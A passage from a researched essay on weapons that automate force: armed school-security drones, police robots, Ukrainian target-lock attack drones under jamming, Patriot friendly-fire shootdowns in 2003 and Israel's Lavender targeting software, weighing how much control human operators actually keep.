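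Kenneth Trump, another school security consultant, would rather spend the money on adults who know the students and can step in before anyone brings a gun. Marguerite Roza, an education finance professor at Georgetown University, put the cost of the drones at about $20 per student per year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. But Hartman reports a price of about $8 per student per month, or $96 a year, which would still make the drones cheaper than an officer, but by a smaller margin. A Texas bill that was pending in April 2025 would have let schools use drones in place of the armed guards that state law requires. The bill fits Couchman's worry that officials would treat robots as "a response to austerity."

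Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union expects police to overuse remote force because it is easy and safe for them. He compares it to the Taser, which was meant to replace the gun but often became an additional tool, or even a way to punish people. Mithril says its drones are only for potentially lethal situations. Marston has said they would not break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if one of the students pulled a knife. A knife fight can be lethal, but it is much more common than a massacre and harder to judge from a thousand miles away. The company is also developing similar systems for workplaces and houses of worship.

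### Police robots from Dallas to Sacramento

American police had already killed a man with a robot. On 8 July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, cornered Micah Johnson, who had shot five officers dead. After negotiating with him for hours, they put explosives on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to him and set them off. The robot was crude, and people made the entire decision. Whether or not one agrees with their choice, the police had hours to consider alternatives that a crew with 45 seconds would not have time to weigh.

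Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a plan similar to Mithril's in June 2022, days after the Uvalde school shooting. It proposed drones with electric-shock weapons that could stop a school shooter in under 60 seconds. A majority of Axon's ethics board had recently voted against even a small police trial of such drones. Nine members resigned, and Axon halted the project. It does not appear to have restarted, since The Spokesman-Review described the work only as halted in July 2026. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who was one of the nine, now criticizes the Deltona drones too. He told the Wall Street Journal that schools could spend the money on their mental health crisis.

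On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, probably with explosives, as in Dallas. After protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December, banned the practice for the time being and sent the policy back to a committee. Many opponents evidently objected to police killing by machine even with a person in control.

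Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, a year before Sharkey made his prediction. Police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching towards Delhi in February 2024. The pilots could choose where to drop the gas but had little control over whom it hurt, since gas can reach an elderly man at the edge of a protest as easily as someone throwing stones.

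In June 2026 the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, published a video of a gentler use of a drone, to disarm a man with a knife. According to Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*, the man had hidden in a cluttered house and did not respond to negotiators. Deputies flew the drone inside, found him in a corner of the garage and pulled the knife from his hand with a strong magnet attached to the drone. Officials called it a "nationwide first". A summary line above the article describes the man as apparently unconscious. If he was, the drone overcame no resistance, but deputies still avoided walking up to an armed man who might have woken.

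About 1,500 American police agencies use drones, by the Los Angeles Police Department's count. Some have ruled out arming them. The Metropolitan Police Department's rules for drones in Washington, DC, *Uses and Parameters*, forbid all weapons on them, including less-lethal ones. Sharkey's argument leaves out decisions like this, though a police department can usually rewrite its own rules more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

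### Necessity, proportionality and last resort

Human rights law sets stricter conditions for force in policing than the law of war does for attacks on enemy fighters. Under the 1990 United Nations Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which spell out these conditions for police, officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. Any force must be necessary for a legitimate aim, such as protecting someone or making a lawful arrest, and proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and the aim. "Proportionality" has a different meaning in the law of war. Officers may kill intentionally only as a last resort, when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

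The Principles are not a treaty, and American courts apply a looser test, whether an officer's force was "objectively reasonable". They are still a useful standard for Deltona. Oborski distinguishes between a child who is carrying a gun, whom the pilots talk to, and one who is firing it, on whom they use force at once. That distinction is consistent with the Principles, which allow officers to skip a warning before using a firearm if giving it would put lives at risk. Going straight to pepper gel during a shooting therefore seems defensible too. But under the Principles, governments should also evaluate less-lethal weapons carefully to reduce the danger to bystanders. Florida bought the drones before evaluating them and plans to do the evaluation while students are in the building.

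Human Rights Watch argued in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) that a fully autonomous weapon could not meet these conditions, because each depends on judging a particular situation and programmers cannot foresee every situation. It also argued that a machine cannot understand a frightened person's intentions or calm him down, as a good officer sometimes can. Suppose a student wrestles the gun from an attacker and stands holding it. A camera records a teenager with a gun in a corridor full of screaming children. An officer might notice that the boy is crying, that he is pointing the gun at the floor and that another boy lies beside him, and conclude that no force is necessary. A programmer could write a rule for this case once it was known, but that rule would not cover other unforeseen cases.

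There is no good evidence yet that software can judge whether force is necessary against a particular person as well as people do. Officers also get this wrong, sometimes fatally, and the technology keeps improving, so it may be too strong to say that software cannot do it. A defender of autonomous police drones could argue that a machine only has to make fewer mistakes than a terrified officer, and that it never needs to shoot in self-defence because it has no life to protect. A piloted drone has the second advantage too, so it is no reason to remove the pilot. The remaining arguments for removing the pilot are speed and staff costs, but neither helps to show that force is necessary in a given case.

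The objection is weaker for less-lethal force. Human Rights Watch was writing mainly about killing, which must meet the strictest conditions. The use of pepper gel must still be necessary and proportionate, but a student sprayed by mistake will usually recover, and officials can apologize to him. For the same reason, a government that would never let software shoot people might let it spray them. A treaty under the CCW might not prevent this, because it might cover only lethal weapons or only war.

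## Ukraine's target-lock drones, where a person chooses and the machine finishes

Russian troops jam the radio signals that carry Ukrainian drone pilots' commands and the drones' video, so these pilots cannot rely on their connection the way Mithril's pilots presumably can. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have *target lock*, also called terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on his screen, and the drone can follow and strike it even if the connection fails on the way.

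The most common attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives. The pilot steers using video from the drone's camera, usually viewed through goggles, and crashes the drone into the target.

### Why pilots lose contact just before impact

Kateryna Bondar described two ways Russia jams drones in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Powerful equipment disrupts signals over large areas, while portable jammers protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around something valuable. A drone can fly normally until it enters that circle, so the pilot loses contact with it seconds before impact. Ukrainian jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones too.

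Hills and buildings also block radio signals. A pilot with a clear signal while his drone is high may lose it as the drone descends behind a ridge.

Larger drones often use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives sometimes turn the antenna away from the satellite and break the connection. *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of that report, gives the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, as an example.

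Bondar reports that even a working link can lag by two to three seconds. A truck going 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

### A Bumblebee at Borysivka

In a target-lock attack, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and marks it. Software then tracks the target across camera images and steers the drone towards it. The pilot can usually take back control while the connection to the drone lasts. If the connection fails, the drone continues towards the last target the pilot marked.

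The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses there. One pilot sent two ordinary drones at the warehouses, but Russian jammers stopped both. Another pilot, called Lipa, then tried with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

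Lipa pointed one of the Bumblebee's cameras at the eastern side of a building. His navigator, Bober, checked the picture and a digital map and agreed that this was the target. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone dived on its own. It lost contact with both men during the dive but kept correcting its course and speed. It exploded against an outside wall, and another drone filmed the impact. It was unclear whether any soldiers were hurt, but Lipa expected the Russian team to move.

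The newspaper also watched a test of Underdog, a target-lock module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. A test pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car and took his hands off the controls. Just before the drone reached the windscreen, he took over again and steered it away. The driver tried for half an hour to shake the drone off, but failed. The test was easy, in daylight and with no other traffic, but it shows that a pilot can call off a locked attack while his link works. When the drone's camera passed over the van where the pilot was sitting, the software gave him the option of locking onto that too, so it was up to him to choose a proper target.

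Some of the evidence that target lock works under jamming comes from video that Russian forces intercepted. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such feed, in which a Ukrainian drone locks onto a target and continues after losing its signal.

### How often the drones hit

According to Bondar, autonomous navigation on the final approach raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may leave a tank damaged but not destroyed. Bondar based her report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed on these figures, but they are estimates, not the results of a trial, and some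 of the people who gave them sell the equipment.

Bondar says this makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That matches her figures only if the starting success rate is near 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

Sources disagree about the hit rate without target lock. Bondar's interviewees put it at 10 to 15 percent for most missions and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. But in a 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official put it at 30 to 50 percent for most units and as low as 10 percent for new pilots. If the official was right, target lock only about doubles an ordinary unit's hit rate.

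Soldiers and technicians who work with such weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. But DroneXL (2026), a trade site summarizing the newspaper's investigation, puts the hit rate of Schmidt's drones at over 70 percent. These accounts may be compatible, because target lock should help most when the pilot is a beginner or the target has a jammer, and it may add nothing for an expert with a clear signal. A single hit rate for all drones would not show this difference.

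The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a target-lock module that costs about $50 to $100. Such software could once recognize a target from 300 metres away, and can now do so from an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told CSIS that he wants to make drones fully autonomous.

Few drones had target-lock guidance in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with artificial intelligence that year, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that the real total might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted this guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million.

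Supplies have since grown, but published numbers are well short of a million. NORDA had provided more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025, when drones under full human control were still far more common. In April 2026 a source close to Perennial Autonomy, the American company behind the Bumblebee and the Hornet, told the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine's drone forces had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees.

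In August 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry counted more than 70 systems with artificial intelligence or machine vision in use against Russian targets, according to Главком's *Штучний інтелект допомагає ЗСУ нищити ворога*. This figure counts designs, so it does not show what share of drones carry them. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) reports that the ministry aims to put this technology on every drone at the front.

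### The arithmetic of drones per hit

Suppose each drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, and the crew sends drones until one hits. Let *N* be the average number they need. They always use at least one drone. With probability 1 − *p* the first one misses, and they still need another *N* on average. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*.

One hit takes 10 drones on average at a hit rate of 10 percent, 5 at 20 percent, and about 1.3 at 75 percent. This roughly matches Bondar's finding that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

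An attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. If a plain drone costs $400 and a module adds $100, the module cuts the cost of a hit from $2,000–$4,000 to about $670, or from $1,000 to $670 for a good pilot who already hits 40 percent of the time. The module raises the price of each drone by a quarter, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a quarter, for example from 20 to 25 percent. An army would therefore buy it even if Bondar's interviewees had exaggerated a great deal.

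The formula assumes that one miss does not make another more likely, but at Borysivka the jammers that stopped the first drone were still there for the second. Suppose drones hit 28 percent of the time where there is no jammer and 2 percent where there is one. If crews fly equal numbers at both kinds of target, the average hit rate is 15 percent, which suggests about 7 drones per hit, but a target with a jammer would take 50. Target lock is most valuable against these targets, which are often the ones the enemy thought worth protecting.

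### Why one autonomous step leads to the next

Automating the final approach also makes it more worthwhile to automate the earlier steps, because a drone that reaches the target area will then probably hit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of drones reach the target area and 25 percent of those hit, for an overall hit rate of 15 percent. Better navigation that gets 80 percent of drones to the area would raise the overall rate to 20 percent, a gain of 5 points. With a target lock that hits 95 percent of the time, the same improvement in navigation would raise the overall rate from 57 to 76 percent, a gain of 19 points. The same effect occurs whenever several steps must all succeed.

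Jamming adds to this pressure because the Russians can respond to longer-range locks by jamming a wider area. A lock from 400 metres, which early versions of Underdog allowed, beats a portable jammer with a radius of 300 metres. By summer 2025 Underdog could lock from 2 kilometres. But in July 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry described a Russian system that disrupts Starlink over about 20 square kilometres, according to Daily Sabah's *Russian jammers target Musk's Starlink to blunt Ukraine drones*. If that area is a circle with the jammer in the middle, its radius is about 2.5 kilometres. A pilot using Starlink to fly a drone towards a target beside the jammer would lose the connection before he was close enough to lock on from 2 kilometres. He would need a longer-range lock, or software that could look for the target without him.

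Ukraine has already started to go beyond target lock with its long-range drones. The defence ministry says an operator controls them at first, but onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once they reach a chosen area (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). Drones said to choose targets themselves, such as Russia's V2U, also go beyond target lock. Errors are more likely on longer independent flights. An expert quoted in УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

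Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy. Some trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's signals without radio, so he can watch and steer until impact as long as the cable doesn't break. Such drones now make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Satellite links can also keep the pilot connected, and a crew member says in The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (2026) that his unit's new drones "don't lose signal". If jamming were the only problem, Ukraine could solve much of it without giving up human control.

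A cable does not solve the shortage of soldiers, since each drone still needs its own pilot. Russia has many more troops, and Bondar found that Ukrainian commanders' main aim was to replace people in combat with machines. Target lock helps because soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, while flying an FPV drone entirely by hand takes long practice.

Letting one person direct many drones would save more. A Ukrainian system called Pasika already lets one operator manage dozens, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. If 30 drones reach their targets over ten minutes, the operator has an average of 20 seconds to decide on each. The operator could easily become the slowest part of the system, and commanders would then want software to make some of the decisions.

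The Fourth Law has a five-step plan to make drones more autonomous. Target lock is the first step, followed by drones that drop a bomb and return, software that finds targets itself, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. In the end, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and give it a point on a map.

Any organization with more drones than pilots has a reason to need fewer operators, as Roborder's plans already show. Jamming would matter less to police and border forces, which rarely face military jammers.

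### Who has chosen, and who can still stop it

Lipa's attack was at level 1 on Sharkey's scale, with a human in the loop, because two men studied a particular building before they started the attack. Once the link failed, nobody could stop the drone, so the human was out of the loop for the last part of the flight. Even so, neither the Red Cross nor the Pentagon counts such a drone as autonomous.

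The length of that last part depends on how far away the drone can lock on. A longer range defeats jammers, but it also leaves more time for the situation to change after the pilot has lost control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. A person walking at normal speed covers about 15 metres in that time, so a civilian would have to be almost beside the target already to walk into the explosion. If the drone locks on from 2 kilometres away, it takes 72 seconds to arrive, and a civilian could walk about 100 metres, from the far end of a street that the pilot never saw.

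The pilot's choice can also depend less on his own judgment as the software finds more of the targets. According to Janes's source, the Bumblebee can identify targets "which the human operator then chooses from", a level 2 arrangement. The Hornet highlights and ranks objects before an operator approves some of them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, which is closer to level 3. One person quoted in Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda praised the software for drawing a box around a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not see. A pilot who cannot see the target has little basis for judging whether the software has identified it correctly.

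Software may adjust a pilot's choice after he has made it. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) cites a pilot called Mex, who had hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said his system knows what cars, motorcycles and other objects look like, and that if he places his mark from 2 or 3 kilometres away, the system adjusts it to the car. This helps when the car is alone, but if an army truck and a bus are side by side, the correction could move the mark from one to the other, and the pilot might lose his link before he noticed.

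### Ordinary missile practice, or a safeguard removed

Defenders of target lock can point out that soldiers have used similar weapons for decades. With the American Javelin anti-tank missile, a soldier locks onto a tank and fires, and the missile steers itself while he takes cover. Artillery crews cannot call back a shell and often have never seen their target, whereas Lipa and Bober watched live pictures of theirs until the dive began. Defenders can argue that the drone is a slower, cheaper missile, and that people don't generally think of a Javelin as deciding to kill.

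The defenders also have a point that the alternatives can endanger bystanders. When a target is protected by jamming, an ordinary drone usually crashes, perhaps somewhere the pilot did not intend, and he gets no chance to change his mind. The crew then sends another or calls in artillery. One accurate drone may well put fewer bystanders in danger than eight inaccurate ones. The New York Times notes that GPS-guided missiles and laser-guided bombs, which generals praised for their precision, have often struck the wrong places and killed innocent people.

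Critics can reply that a piloted drone had an advantage over a missile, because a person watched until impact and could still turn it away. The law of war requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A pilot with no picture will not learn that anything has changed. A soldier trying to surrender to a drone also depends on a person seeing him raise his hands. CSIS opens its report by quoting a captured Russian who had seen only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered.

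Price also weakens the comparison. A Javelin costs well over $100,000, so soldiers mostly save it for tanks and other valuable targets. A $500 drone is cheap enough to send after a man on a motorcycle. Vehicles on roads are also harder to identify as military targets than tanks in a field. Ukrainian commanders told Reuters, in the report Daily Sabah carried, that Russian forces move fuel in milk trucks and supplies in civilian cars. One commander's crews had hit water tankers and learned from the flames that they held petrol. The next tanker may be carrying water, and a pilot who has lost the video feed cannot spare a driver who stops and gets out.

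Such attacks are difficult to check afterwards. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons working with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. The second drone at Borysivka recorded the impact but could not have stopped the attack.

The comparison with missiles seems fair for a tank in an open field, where civilians are unlikely and jamming leaves no better option. It is much weaker for a car on a public road or a single person, whose status can change in the seconds after the lock. Manufacturers can also build drones that abort the attack when the link breaks, as the Blaze, a Latvian drone that intercepts other aircraft, does by destroying itself. Ukraine has a strong reason to refuse this rule for ground attacks, because it would defeat the purpose of target lock under jamming, but a police force flying drones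 over people would not have that excuse.

Ukraine says a human must make any decision to strike. Its defence ministry's rules also forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception", according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. That requirement may apply only to drones that shoot down other drones. If it also covers attacks on ground targets, target lock will often break it, because the pilot is most likely to lose the video feed in the final stage.

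## Patriot and Lavender, where people approved or could veto

Ukraine's rule that people must verify targets helps only if those people can spot a mistake and act on it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft that the system had classified as missiles, although soldiers were in charge of the batteries. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that software called Lavender had listed tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often took about 20 seconds to approve bombing one of them.

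### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery uses a radar, computers and missile launchers to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars*, by the US Army psychologist John Hawley (2017), describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it (a human "on the loop"). The operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

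The computer classifies whatever the radar detects and shows operators its conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who sees a missile icon therefore sees little of the evidence behind that classification.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Hawley calls its software "brittle" because it handles ambiguous situations badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for people to direct each engagement, so crews switched it on. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system, then cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced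 crews. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

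The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile on their screen, coming directly at them. The software classified objects partly by how they flew, and the Tornado's flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile when it began its descent. Those criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq.

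The battery also sent the aircraft a coded "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder was faulty, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded it. A transponder without power might not have answered a query in that code either.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training used generic threats and gave them little practice at recognizing false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could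 not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British list of causes is more useful for judging human supervision. The broken transponder was so dangerous because the crew had no other good way to check the computer's identification of the jet.

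It is unclear whether a soldier approved this shot or failed to stop it. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone set it to "ready".

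Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One Patriot battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also concluded that the jet was a missile, and that the battery was its target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches, which killed White.

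Hawley writes instead that interference had produced a false radar track and that there was no missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its radar to search for a ballistic missile and detected White's jet.

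Hawley's version is probably closer to the truth. The Post noted that the official summary didn't explain how operators could mistake a plane for a much faster missile. A false track would explain it. If he is right, nobody decided to fire, and the standby rule, which commanders had added to give people more control, failed because one short order had a consequence the officer did not expect.

The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each radar shows a false missile in one hour out of every 1,000. If the faults are independent, both radars will show one in the same hour only about once in a million hours. But if the same interference affects both, the second report is almost no extra evidence that the missile is real. Operators who see only icons cannot easily tell whether the faults are independent or shared.

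An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why a reliable system raised so many false alarms

Patriot did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and a probable ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

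With so many friendly aircraft, even rare errors matter. If the software correctly recognized 99.99 percent of the 41,000 friendly flights, it would still mistake about 4 for missiles. Together with the nine real missiles, that would make 13 alarms, nearly a third of them false. A crew told that the system is 99.99 percent reliable would be badly misled about how to respond to an alarm. The actual proportion was fairly close to this. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft.

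The board noted that the operating rules were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In such an attack nearly every alarm would be real, so trusting the computer would be sensible. But the Army taught crews the same trust for a war in which many friendly aircraft were flying.

### What the military changed

An Army briefing in July 2003 recommended running the batteries manually and marking out safe areas for friendly aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later added satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters and improved the software that identifies and tracks aircraft, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. The British recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning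 for every kind of transponder failure.

The most drastic change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley thinks this took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

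Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong. Trainees now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classifications. But the Army has not lengthened training much, and it routinely transfers soldiers before they become really good at the job. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes when something unscripted happened.

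### A time budget for a veto

A simple formula gives an upper limit on how long an operator can spend on each alarm:

review time = (distance ÷ speed − detection time − weapon reaction time) ÷ number of simultaneous alarms

A threat takes its distance divided by its speed to arrive. The computer uses some of that time to detect and classify the object, and the interceptor needs some to launch and reach it. The operator must divide the rest among all the alarms on the screen.

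Suppose a missile is 60 kilometres away and flying at 1 kilometre per second, so it will arrive in 60 seconds. If detection takes 10 seconds and the weapon needs 20, the operator has 30 seconds left. The table varies one or two of these invented numbers at a time.

| Distance | Speed | Simultaneous alarms | Review time per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 1 km/s | 1 | 30 seconds |
| 60 km | 1 km/s | 3 | 10 seconds |
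| 60 km | 1 km/s | 10 | 3 seconds |
| 60 km | 2 km/s | 1 | 0 seconds |
| 120 km | 1 km/s | 1 | 90 seconds |
| 120 km | 1 km/s | 10 | 9 seconds |

Because detection and launch still take the same amount of time, doubling the missile's speed eliminates the review time, while doubling the detection distance triples it. An army that wants people to have a real veto may therefore gain more from a longer-range radar than from improving the operators' display.

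A veto exists in name only when the operator doesn't have time for a useful check. Suppose an operator needs 3 seconds to notice an alarm, 7 to compare it with a list of friendly flights, and 5 to decide and press the button. In 30 seconds, he can check two alarms properly. If ten arrive together, he can check two and let the other eight shots go ahead unchecked, or glance at all ten. Either way, every shot would be logged as supervised by a person. Checking all ten properly in that time would take five operators.

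If the operator runs out of time in semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire at the alarms he hasn't reached, so a real missile may get through. In automatic mode, it fires at all of them, so it may shoot down a friendly aircraft. Automatic fire can be the better choice for a camp under missile attack, but it would be a terrible choice for the man at the fuel depot's fence, because a guard who needs more time can usually wait.

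The formula also assumes that the operator is ready when the alarm sounds. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described his crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If an inattentive operator spends 20 of his 30 seconds working out what is going on, he has 10 left to decide.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, which was enough time for a check. They could have waited for the flight path to change or, if they had been properly connected to another unit, asked it about the aircraft. But they lacked good information and had learned not to doubt the system, so more time alone might not have saved the aircraft.

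### Lavender, a list with no weapon attached

Lavender fires nothing. As a decision-support system, it falls outside the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, however automatic its use may become.

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) made the Lavender system public in *‘Lavender’*, an article in +972 Magazine. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and used artificial intelligence to find targets. They told him that in the war's first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas's military wing or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

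The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explained how Lavender scores people in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). They had published a paper on the software in June 2026. Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group or be close to one. Its inputs include phone locations, messages, payments, surveillance footage and family relations. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a target.

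Rehak says Lavender uses *positive-unlabeled learning*. Developers give a program examples of known members of a group, along with data on many people whose status is unknown. The program learns patterns typical of the known members and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Without a confirmed set of civilians, developers may find it hard to measure how often the program marks civilians as members. Poor examples make this worse. Fortune (2024) reported that the dataset included some civil defence workers, so the software might have given other rescue workers high scores too.

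According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications in September 2024 and found methods that could link someone to an armed group because he shared a chat group with its members or often changed his phone or address. People in Gaza also change phones and addresses because bombing has driven them from home. Human Rights Watch cautioned that it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

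### One in ten, and 20 seconds

Abraham reports that the army gave officers blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. An officer described having "zero added value" beyond rubber-stamping the software's choices.

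The army allegedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. This most naturally means that one in ten people on the list did not belong there, or about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. Fortune's wording, that the system was "only 90% accurate", could also mean that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of all the people it scored, but the reported list is far too short for that. If Lavender scored a million people, of whom 30,000 were militants, and was wrong about 10 percent of each group, it would mark 27,000 militants and 97,000 others.

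An average error rate of 10 percent can hide large differences. For example, if 5 percent of 30,000 people with very high scores were wrongly listed, along with 30 percent of 7,000 people just above the threshold, there would be 3,600 errors. That is still about one in ten overall, but more than half of the errors would be among the 7,000. A careful army would spend most of its checking time on those 7,000. Lowering the threshold to get more targets would add the people whose classification was least certain.

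Checking a target's sex catches few of these mistakes. If ten names in a hundred are wrong and two of the ten are women, the check removes those two and leaves eight wrongly listed men. Families were also in danger because, the sources said, the army usually bombed listed men at home at night, using another system, Where's Daddy?, to track them. Two sources claimed that early rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. Officers set those rules, which would have applied even if every name on the list had been correct.

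Officers using Lavender were also under less time pressure than Patriot crews, who had to decide before a missile could hit. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes each, a hundred officers would need a little over 15 such days. An opportunity to strike a particular man may be brief, but officers can investigate whether he is a militant before it arises. If the sources are right, the army's use of 20-second approvals was a choice about staffing and speed.

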